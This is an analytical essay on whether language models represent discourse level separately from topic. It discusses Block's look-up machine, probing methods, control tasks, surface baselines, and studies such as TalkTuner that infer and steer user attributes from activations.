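In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses using only a list. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and Block imagined programmers writing down every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could reply sensibly for the whole hour.

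An even simpler machine for definitions could be a table with a row for each term, a column for each audience and a definition in each cell. Suppose someone filled the cells with the answers of a model that does have a shared level representation. The two systems would then give identical output for every term and audience in the table. The weak conclusion would be true even of the table, since the state of its search differs between the "child" and "specialist" columns. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, memorisation is compatible with representation if representing something only means carrying information about it.

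Block's conclusion about intelligence is controversial. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its internal processes. The question about discourse level doesn't depend on who is right, because a shared level representation is by definition a kind of internal process.

Another of Block's examples is less famous but closer to the question of whether a model has a shared representation of level or separate routines for each topic. Humans meet Martians who behave just as they do, and psychologists then discover that the two species have very different mental mechanisms. Block compares this to the choice an engineer faces in designing a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. The machine could apply its rules to the English directly, or it could first translate the sentences into a logical language in which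 the rules are simpler.

Neither of those designs is a look-up table. Likewise, if a look-up table were ruled out for definitions, the model could still be using either separate routines for each topic or a representation of level shared across topics.

### What memory limits and new cases rule out

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block considers an estimate, which he calls arbitrary, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, the list would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. The size objection still applies to the claim that real language models work by look-up.

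Size, however, would not be the main obstacle to a table of ordinary definitions that covered common words for a few standard readers. One of the dictionaries behind the *COMPILING* dataset covers about 69,000 words, and four 40-word definitions of each would total about 11 million words. By comparison, Llama 2, a model from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*), and its largest version has 70 billion parameters.

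Models also store some of the text they train on. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a passage as memorised if a prompt shorter than the passage can make the model reproduce it. By this measure, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised some of the sentences chosen at random from Wikipedia, and bigger models had memorised more.

Prompts can describe too many new things for even the largest Llama 2 model to store a separate definition of each. Suppose one in a thousand of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences describes an invented object that a user might want defined. That makes 10¹² descriptions, or about 14 for each of the model's parameters, even before allowing for different readers.

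This argument depends on the size of the model, so it no longer rests on output alone. Block similarly argues that researchers who redefined intelligence as sensible conversation without an explosion of search would already be setting a condition on internal processing.

A model's success on new cases also counts against pure look-up. In one experiment Yetman describes, researchers trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello without telling it the rules, and it made legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. They then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing and tested it on the full range of games, where 99.98 percent of its moves were legal.

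In the other experiment, researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name new codes. The correct name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the pairs were randomly shuffled. The researchers then rotated the colour space, so that each code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36 percent. It probably didn't rely on remembered pairs, because the rotated pairs were unlikely to be in its training data.

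The two experiments make it implausible that language models in general are just look-up tables, but neither was about audiences, and a particular model might still rely heavily on stored text when it defines "cat" for a child. Millière and Buckner suggest treating look-up as a null hypothesis and asking what evidence would refute it. They conclude that models can both repeat large parts of their training data and blend patterns from it into new text.

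Yetman rejects the look-up account but also denies that any behaviour is diagnostic of a representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, yet she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every possible route, or she may have a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school.

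A model's equivalent of turning right could be a habit of using short, common words whenever the prompt mentions a child. This would work well for defining cats and rain, but in algebra it could produce "Each field is a ring", which a child wouldn't understand. Only a test on a subject like algebra would expose the habit. Yetman also cites a real case, in which BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether they shared words. This worked on common tests but not on examples designed to make the shortcut fail.

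Failure is also hard to interpret, since Maha could have an accurate map and still run into roadworks. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test of whether models can keep track of other people's beliefs. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 got this right but often failed when the bag was transparent, which looks like reliance on a memorised puzzle. Later work found that many of these errors went away when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies, so part of the model's difficulty was with transparent bags rather than beliefs. Likewise, a model that gives a child a bad definition of "escrow" may represent level well but have a poor grasp of escrow.

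### How far a result should shift the odds

Evidence can favour a hypothesis without proving it. The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly it does so. It is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if a rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The table shows how likely a model might be, under each hypothesis, to write suitable definitions for both a child and a specialist. **All the figures are invented**, and only the differences between them matter.

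| Hypothesis | Familiar word | Invented animal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared level representation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Topic-bound routines | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Stored definitions | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Stored definitions get 0.30 for the invented animal because a model might manage by adapting a stored definition of "mole".

Suppose someone initially considers a shared level representation and stored definitions equally likely, and ignores the third hypothesis for now. Success with a familiar word has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of a shared representation from 50 to 51 percent. Success with the invented animal has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.30, or 3, which raises it from 50 to 75 percent.

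Benzon's ten familiar words provide little more evidence than one would, because the successes aren't independent. If the web contains plenty of children's definitions of "cat", it probably contains plenty for "rain" too. Even if the successes were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds by only about 1.7.

The value of 0.90 for a shared representation may be too high, because a definition of an invented animal is unusual text, and models often do worse when the correct output is unusual. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

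If 0.60 is more realistic than 0.90, success would double the odds of a shared representation over stored definitions instead of tripling them. The change matters even more for failure, which would cut the odds to four sevenths of their previous value (0.40 / 0.70) instead of one seventh (0.10 / 0.70).

The invented animal barely helps to distinguish a shared level representation from topic-bound routines, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06 again. If each of the three hypotheses starts at a probability of one third, success with the invented animal would put a shared representation at 44 percent, topic-bound routines at 41 percent and stored definitions at 15 percent.

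Patterns of error across topics might be better evidence. Ku and colleagues note that psychologists inferred mental representations from people's errors before they had modern tools for observing the brain. Suppose the phrase "for my five-year-old's science teacher" sometimes leads a model to write for a child instead of the teacher. If one shared variable sets the level of every explanation, the phrase should cause this error whether the topic is rain, trees or escrow. If the model uses a separate routine for each topic, the error could appear for some topics but not others.

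Even an error that appeared in every subject would not prove that the model has a shared representation of level. The model might identify the reader in one step common to all subjects, wrongly classify the reader as a child, and then simplify each subject with a separate routine. Only its representation of the audience would be shared, yet its definitions could look exactly like those of a model with a shared representation of level.

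## Reading the difficulty and formality of a text from activations

A model could produce the same definitions using one representation of level shared across topics or separate routines for each topic, so telling these apart requires evidence from the activations. Most existing evidence comes from models reading text. It is fairly easy to collect texts of known difficulty, record a model's activations as it reads them, and try to predict the difficulty from those activations.

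### How a linear probe works

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 texts, half written for children and half for specialists. The model reads each text, and the experimenter saves one activation vector h. It usually comes from the last token at a particular layer, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

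score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the text is for specialists. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model alone. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses a probe of this kind on sentences, chooses the weights to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label of text i) + α‖w‖²

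The first part is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels of the N training texts. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of those texts. If the label is a number, such as a difficulty rating, the experimenter can fit the score to it directly.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score measures how far along that direction a text lies. Linear probes are therefore a natural test of the simplest form of shared level representation, in which the same direction would encode the level of texts about rain, trees and contract law.

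The experimenter then tests the probe on texts that weren't in its training data. If it labels 95 percent of them correctly, the activations contain information about level that a weighted sum can extract. The theorem about distinct prompts guarantees less, because it doesn't limit how complicated the extraction might be. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that probes could recover how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, although the models' stated grades did not reveal it.

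### Control tasks and surface baselines

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that this can be a serious problem. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 labels. They also built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed label from the same set, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because these labels are random, a probe can only predict them by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

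| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words, and even the linear probe memorised a lot.

A probe for discourse level could memorise subjects in the same way. If most of the training texts about eigenvalues are for specialists, it can learn to recognise eigenvalues instead of level. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could similarly exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the paper uses two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Both would be good controls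 for level if subject replaced position. A probe that only recognised subjects would do no better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each subject.

There is some dispute about what a high control score means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74 percent on random part-of-speech labels, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. The activations identify the word, which is half of what the probe needs. Low selectivity is probably best read as a warning that the probe could have memorised the labels.

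High selectivity does not guarantee that the activations encode discourse level either. A probe that read only sentence length would do well on real levels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property in question, which is too generous for discourse level.

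Detecting this problem requires a surface baseline, which predicts the same labels from features that can be counted without the model, such as word and sentence length. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, using 1,128 exam-style questions that educators had sorted into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Linear probes on four models identified the level about 90 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing. But a classifier using only weighted word counts reached 73 percent, since questions at different levels tend to contain different verbs, such as "define" or "design". Word counts alone were therefore enough to achieve most of the probes' improvement over guessing.

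The remaining 17 points could reflect something deeper, or just surface features that word counts miss. The probes sometimes confused "apply" with "create", which is three levels higher, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect that this is because both kinds of question often take the form of a command. Word counts don't capture sentence form very well. (The taxonomy also ranks what a question asks someone to do, which isn't the same as how hard the question is to read.)

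### Complexity and formality from seven pairs

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) did not train a probe in their earlier study, *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*. They defined simple language as language for children or non-native speakers, and complex language as language for academics or experts, which is close to discourse level. They took seven pairs of simple and complex expressions, including "doctor" and "medical practitioner", and "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". For each pair, they subtracted the vector of the simple expression from that of the complex one. The two expressions mean roughly the same thing, so the subtraction should cancel most of the meaning and leave the difference in style. They averaged the seven differences to get a complexity vector, and used seven other pairs, such as "yeah" and "yes", to get a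 formality vector.

To rate a new text, they averaged the cosine similarity between each word's vector and the complexity vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. They tested the method by using it to pick the more complex, or more formal, of two texts with similar meanings. The table compares the best averaged result with a baseline that treats rarer words as more complex and more formal.

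| Test | Style vector (%) | Word frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 86.2 | 83.2 |
| Complexity, sentences | 76.5 | 51.0 |
| Formality, words and phrases | 76.8 | 61.0 |
| Formality, sentences | 86.7 | 41.4 |

For single words and phrases, the complexity vector did little better than word frequency, although rescaling the activations raised its score to about 90 percent. For sentences, the vector still worked fairly well, while word frequency was useless. Impressively, seven pairs were enough, and a vector built partly from medical and legal expressions worked on encyclopedia sentences. A shared direction for level would produce this sort of result.

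The encyclopedia test pairs sentences from Wikipedia with simplified versions, which are probably shorter, and neither of the study's baselines measured sentence length, so scores on this test may partly reflect length. The seed pairs also mix complexity with formality. "Help" and "assist" are used to illustrate complexity but differ at least as much in formality, while "breathing" and "respiratory" are used to illustrate formality but differ in how technical they are. Good scores on both tests therefore don't show that the models represent complexity and formality separately. The study also used older models, such as BERT and the static word vectors of GloVe, which people didn't use to write definitions.

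### What the labels contain

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, studied models that generate text and used a far larger sample. They needed an estimate of text complexity for a tool that breaks activations down into features and uses more features for more complex texts. They trained linear probes on 250,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each and tested them on another 10,000. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the correlation between predicted and actual complexity was 0.766 at layer 4 and peaked at 0.814 at layer 22, where the probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation in complexity.

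The "actual" complexity came from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, which rated each passage on six dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Conceptual density | 25% |
| Vocabulary | 20% |
| Sentence structure | 20% |
| Domain specificity | 15% |
| Logical structure | 10% |
| Dependence on context | 10% |

A language model may be a suitable judge, since *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) notes that prompted models often estimate readability better than traditional formulas do. But the ratings also reflect subject matter. The domain specificity rating covers specialist terms and assumed background knowledge, and the vocabulary rating counts technical terms again. In one of the study's examples, a passage of theoretical particle physics had a complexity of 9.1 out of 10, and the probe predicted 9.19. In another, a set of discussion questions about a novel had a complexity of 5.2, and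 the probe predicted 5.39. A probe could get both roughly right by distinguishing the two subjects, without detecting the level of either text.

These ratings are reasonable for the study's purpose, and specialist knowledge is part of what makes a text demanding. But they make the correlation of 0.814 nearly useless for deciding whether level is separable from subject.

The study also has no surface baseline, so it doesn't show how well counting long words would predict the rating. Yao, Zhang and Du did compare the linear probe with two more flexible methods on Pythia-70M, a tiny model, but all three used the same activations. The correlations were 0.72 for the linear probe and 0.74 and 0.71 for the other two, so using a weighted sum loses little. A correlation of 0.72 from such a small model suggests that a large part of the rating is easy to pick up.

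As further evidence that the probe found something real, they report that it still reached 0.72 when they kept only the 200 directions along which Gemma's activations varied most, about a tenth of the total, compared with 0.79 for all of them. They argue that a probe relying on memorisation would have needed many more directions. That seems right, but memorisation isn't the main worry with 250,000 passages. Those 200 directions probably have a lot to do with subject and genre, so a probe that mostly recognised physics papers would pass the same test.

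Genre seems easy to read from a model's activations. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Mistral-7B. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's members that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best classifier scored 0.98 on machine-written passages in five categories, such as narrative, explanation and code. On real web pages in eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71. Both results beat a control in which the same model had random parameters, so the model's training had made genre easier to extract.

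Genre is register in the broad sense. A sports report and a personal blog differ in subject, in the writer's relation to the reader and usually in difficulty. The control with random parameters can't show which of these differences a probe uses, because training could make any of them easier to extract. A probe for discourse level that succeeds on a varied collection of texts may only be distinguishing genres and ranking them by difficulty.

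### Testing a probe on unfamiliar texts

If a probe has found level itself, it should keep working when the subject and source of the texts change. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, using 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages. Their labels were the levels of the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. They probed seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for search and comparison. Their surface baseline used only the length of the essay and the average length of its sentences and words.

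They scored each probe with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error expected by chance)

Here, "by chance" means shuffling the same predictions among the essays. Perfect predictions score 1 and shuffled ones score 0 on average. In one condition, the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. In the other, the researchers left a collection out of training and tested the probe on that collection.

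| Predictor | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Best probe | 0.740 | 0.520 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The average probe beat the surface baseline by 0.141 on collections in the training data but by only 0.043 on unfamiliar ones. Most of what the probes had learned beyond simple lengths evidently applied only to the training collections.

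Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1 (lower intermediate), and only one of the 488 essays in one of the English collections is below it. A probe that recognises Italian can therefore rule out the upper levels without assessing how well an essay is written. Each collection also had its own essay questions, which the probes could use to predict the level.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing is not a reliable way to find a language-general measure of proficiency, and they doubt that complexity can be fully disentangled from register, genre and style. Their result is a good reason to distrust any level probe that has only been tested on familiar texts, but it is weaker evidence that models lack a general representation. Five of the nine collections were the only ones in their language, so those tests involved a new language as well as new topics. The labels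 also came from different procedures, including averaged ratings, pairwise comparisons and the level of the learner's course. Even a perfect representation of proficiency would do poorly if B1 meant different things in different collections. The best probe still scored well above the baseline on unfamiliar collections, although choosing it from several hundred combinations of model, layer and probe inflates its score.

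Changing only the topic may reduce probe performance much less. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite work on essays by American students in which probes reached a kappa of about 0.67 on essay questions they had not been trained on. This is only weak evidence, because those probes predicted overall essay scores and the students were similar to one another.

Learner proficiency is also an imperfect stand-in for discourse level, because it describes what a writer can manage rather than what a reader needs. A beginner's essay may be full of errors that no writer of children's books would make, and a fluent writer may choose to write very simply.

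Even a probe that transfers well may not have found a shared variable. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information. They used one dataset from Twitter and one from Reddit. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen rhetorical question above a randomly chosen genuine one, where chance is 0.5. Probes trained on one dataset scored around 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, which looks like decent transfer.

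They then ranked the same questions with each probe and compared the two top fifths. The number of questions in both top fifths, divided by the number in either, was often below 0.2. At 0.2, the top fifths share only a third of their questions, and random rankings would give about 0.11. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was typically 0.2 to 0.4.

The passages each probe scored highly suggest what it was detecting. The probe trained on Reddit gave its highest scores to long arguments in which questions such as "Who but us cares?" introduced the next step. The probe trained on Twitter gave higher scores to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?". Its second-highest score on the Reddit data went to a passage whose questions were genuine requests for information.

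Yao, Anand and colleagues conclude that the models represent rhetorical questions along several directions rather than one. The low cosines probably make these directions look more distinct than they are, because different methods of finding a direction disagreed even on a single dataset. On the Reddit data, the direction between the average rhetorical and average genuine question had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the directions of the trained classifiers. Two estimates of one underlying direction could therefore look quite different. This disagreement between methods less easily explains the contrast between the examples.

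Discourse level could easily behave the same way. A probe trained on texts about animals might rely on talking animals and short sentences, while one trained on texts about law might rely on Latin terms and long noun phrases. Each could do fairly well on the other's texts, because children's books about law also have shorter sentences. Tests that hold content fixed make such shortcuts harder, but it would still be worth checking whether probes trained on different subjects rank the same texts in the same order.

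### Predicting activations from features

All of these probes start from activations and predict a property of the text. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe starts from a list of known features and uses linear regression to predict the activations. Its error is the share of the variation in activations that the features fail to explain:

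unexplained variance = (squared prediction error) / (total squared variation) = 1 − R²

The researchers then remove one set of features, refit the regression and see how much the error grows. The increase measures what that set contributes beyond all the others. If two features are so closely correlated that the regression can use either one, removing just one of them barely increases the error.

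The encoding probe allows comparisons that ordinary probes can't make. In the speech model wav2vec2, it showed that speech sounds account for more of the activations than the speaker's identity does, since removing the features that described speech sounds increased the error more. The accuracy of ordinary probes could suggest the reverse, because they identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent.

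Another result is more relevant to discourse level. Words and grammar are strongly correlated, so a probe for grammatical categories may succeed just by recognising words. In BERT, removing the word features increased the error more than removing the grammatical features, but both increased it, so grammar contributed something that the word features didn't cover.

The same method could be applied to discourse level by predicting activations from a text's subject, sentence length, word frequency, formality and intended reader. If removing the intended reader did not make the predictions less accurate, the apparent success of level probes would probably be due to the other features. If it did, the activations would contain something about the reader that those features miss, although that could still be a surface feature nobody had thought to include. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their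 results depend on the chosen features and that larger, richer sets of features have an advantage.

A small contribution would also be hard to interpret. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, and a variable occupying only one might explain a tiny fraction of the variation but still control how technical the output is, while another could explain much of the variation without affecting the output. As the researchers say, the method is observational, so it can't show which variables the model uses.

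### Recognising a level and choosing one

Recognising how difficult a text is and deciding how difficult to make a new one are different tasks. In the reading studies, every word of the text is a clue to its level. But when someone asks for a definition of rain for a five-year-old, the request is an ordinary adult sentence, so the model has to start writing before it has seen any child-level text.

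There is some reason to expect that recognising a text's level and writing at that level share mechanisms. Models learn by predicting the next token, and a model that can tell a text is for children can predict its next word better. This ability could also keep a definition at a child's level once it has begun that way, but it wouldn't explain how the model starts writing at that level.

Models that are good at judging a text's level aren't necessarily good at writing to one. Prompted models often beat readability formulas at judging how difficult a text is, yet GPT-4's explanations often missed the intended level of education. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also describe work on language tutoring in which models told to write at a certain level drifted towards the middle of the scale as the conversation went on. These findings involve different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose.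 Still, the drift is some evidence against the idea that a model sets a level once and then sticks to it.

A request to simplify a text clearly separates the difficulty of what the model has read from the difficulty of what it should write. Suppose a user pastes in a dense contract and asks for an explanation suited to a ten-year-old. The contract is difficult and the answer should be easy, so a single variable for "the level of this text" can't represent both. An experimenter could train a probe for difficulty on finished texts and apply it at the last token of the prompt. If the probe's score stayed high whoever the reader was, it would be tracking the contract. If the score fell for the ten-year-old but stayed high for a lawyer, the direction that registers difficulty in reading would also carry information about the coming answer, or at least about the reader named in the prompt, which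 probes for user attributes are designed to detect.

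## What models infer about the reader they are writing for

Benzon told ChatGPT who the reader was. When people chat with a model, they are the readers, but they seldom introduce themselves, so the model can only infer who they are from their messages. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil et al., 2024) studies how models infer a user's background from implicit cues and tailor their responses to it.

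A model might represent who the user is separately from how to write for that user. The two usually go together, but a biologist who wants help explaining rain to her five-year-old is a highly educated user who needs a simple answer.

### TalkTuner

Much of the work on inferred users builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard. The dashboard shows what the model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, seems to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change those inferences.

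The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew to train probes. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user assigned an attribute. The education set had 4,500 conversations on 158 topics, with users in three categories: some schooling (less than high school), high school, and college or beyond. The researchers prompted the models to reflect the user's education "directly or indirectly", and a third of the prompts included a suggestion that the user might mention a diploma or degree.

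They trained two kinds of linear probe, which differed in where they took the activations from:

- **Reading probes:** After the user's last message, the researchers inserted the start of a reply, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and used the activations at its last token.
- **Control probes:** They used the activations at the end of the user's last message, with no added sentence. ("Control" here means controlling the model, not a control experiment.)

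They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to its activations. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. The education questions included ones about the central dogma of molecular biology, how a bill becomes a law, and how to start fixing a car engine. The model answered each question twice, once steered towards "college" and once towards "some schooling". GPT-4 then picked which answer was more targeted to a user with a given education, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

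| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

When the researchers used the control probe to steer the model towards less education, it described DNA as "a special book" of instructions and RNA as a delivery boy, and added animal emojis. When they steered it towards more, it explained that cells transcribe DNA into RNA and translate RNA into proteins. Steering towards less education also turned an explanation of supply and demand into a story about kids who want toys, while steering towards more produced a textbook-style passage with "ceteris paribus". The same direction worked for biology and economics, as we would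 expect if the model used a shared representation of level for both subjects.

The test is lenient, though. GPT-4 compared two answers that the researchers had pushed in opposite directions, so the emojis alone could have been enough to tell them apart. The simple answers also look like answers for a child, because they use toys to explain prices, which an adult who left school at 13 probably doesn't need. The "some schooling" category covers elementary and middle school, so many of the imaginary users may have been children, and the direction for education may also capture a good deal of information about age. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model represents the attributes independently.

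As with Benzon's definitions, the two versions differ in content as well as wording. In the simple version, a cell makes a copy of itself and "this new copy is called a protein", which is wrong.

### Why the best reader is not the best steering wheel

For every attribute, reading probes were more accurate but control probes steered better. For education alone, steering failed on four of 30 questions with reading probes and on none with control probes, a difference that could be luck. Across all four attributes, reading probes failed on 15 of 120 questions and control probes on 3, so luck is a much less likely explanation.

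An invented example shows how accuracy and steering can come apart. Suppose an activation vector contains two relevant numbers:

- first number = education + message length
- second number = message length

Subtracting the second number from the first gives education exactly, so a perfect probe has the weights 1 and −1. To make the model treat the user as better educated, an experimenter should raise only the first number. But adding the probe's weights also lowers the second, which signals a shorter message. A large change produces a combination of numbers that no real message would, and later layers may respond unpredictably.

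Chen and colleagues found signs of this problem when they plotted layer 26 activations from the conversations about age and moved those of younger users towards "older adult". Moving the activations along the reading probe's direction pushed them outside their normal range, but moving them a suitable distance along the control probe's direction did not.

They also suggest that the control probes benefited from the variety of tasks in their training data. At the end of a user's message, the model is about to answer a question about gardening, Shakespeare or tax, so a direction that distinguishes users there has a good chance of affecting answers. The reading probe was trained at the end of "I think the education of this user is", where the model is about to name a level of education. Its direction may therefore partly encode the next word, which would be of little use for explaining DNA. The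 researchers also steered at the last token of the input, where they had trained the control probes.

### What an accuracy of 0.96 shows

The sentence that the researchers added for the reading probes practically prompts the model to infer the attribute. Someone who had never wondered about a stranger's schooling could still guess if asked to complete a sentence about it. The reading probes may therefore detect an inference the model would not otherwise have made.

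The control probe avoids this problem, and its accuracy of 0.93 shows that information about education is available without the sentence. But a test on real text suggests that the sentence matters. Chen and colleagues applied their gender probes to five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. The reading probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe only 0.70, where chance is 0.50. They suspect that the control probe did worse because its training data had no requests of this type. Alternatively, the model may do much of the inference only when the sentence prompts it.

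The education labels have a separate weakness. The researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the users' attributes from the conversations, and its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88 percent of conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. They reported no figure for education, because GPT-4 could not determine the level unless the user stated it, and it confused middle school with high school. Yet the probe, which is only a weighted sum of activations, recovered 96 percent of the education labels, which is odd if GPT-4 could not. Perhaps the probe learned how GPT-3.5 writes, and which topics it tends to choose, when it plays someone with little schooling.

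*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) strongly supports this suspicion. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model. It identified education with an accuracy of 0.97, slightly better than either of TalkTuner's probes, and did about as well from the user's messages alone. For the other three attributes, Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the clues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. Garg couldn't run this check for education because the released education data contain only GPT-3.5's conversations.

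Garg concludes that the accuracies do not settle whether the model represents the user, which seems right. The steering results are better evidence, since a classifier of words could not change what the model writes.

TalkTuner's trial with 19 real users adds little evidence about education. The dashboard was right 78 percent of the time after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. But every participant had at least a college degree, so a dashboard that always displayed "college" would have been right about education every time. The errors are more interesting, such as when one woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses and the dashboard then classified her as a man with some schooling.

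Ordinary conversations may require different probes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three models real conversations, along with harmful prompts from another dataset, and asked multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education (school or university) and the complexity of the user's reasoning. The researchers used the models' own answers as labels because they wanted to know what a model infers, whether or not it is true.

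Probes trained on explicit cues about the user had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. A probe that detects stated attributes almost perfectly can evidently miss most of what a model would infer from an ordinary chat. This method has a weakness similar to TalkTuner's first one, because a multiple-choice question about the user prompts an inference at least as directly as an unfinished sentence does.

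### Names, jobs and hobbies

TalkTuner's imaginary users mostly revealed their identities through stereotypes that came from the models that wrote them. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, argue that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. They instead built conversations from templates, which let them vary independently whether users stated their identity and whether they mentioned stereotypical foods, hobbies or traits. All three models they tested largely retained what users stated. The models also inferred attributes from stereotypes when users stated nothing, and for some groups the stereotype outweighed even an explicit statement. But the researchers reused TalkTuner's unfinished sentence for their probes.

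Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, did without the sentence and read the activations at the last token of the prompt. They studied Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. Their probes covered gender, race and social class, each with two categories, but not education. They trained them on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their attributes, and added several controls:

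- **Other people:** Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "rich".
- **No disclosure:** Another 500 prompts were ordinary factual or programming questions that contained no information about the user.
- **Language:** They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages.
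- **Later turns:** They checked that the probes still worked several turns after the user had stated the attribute.

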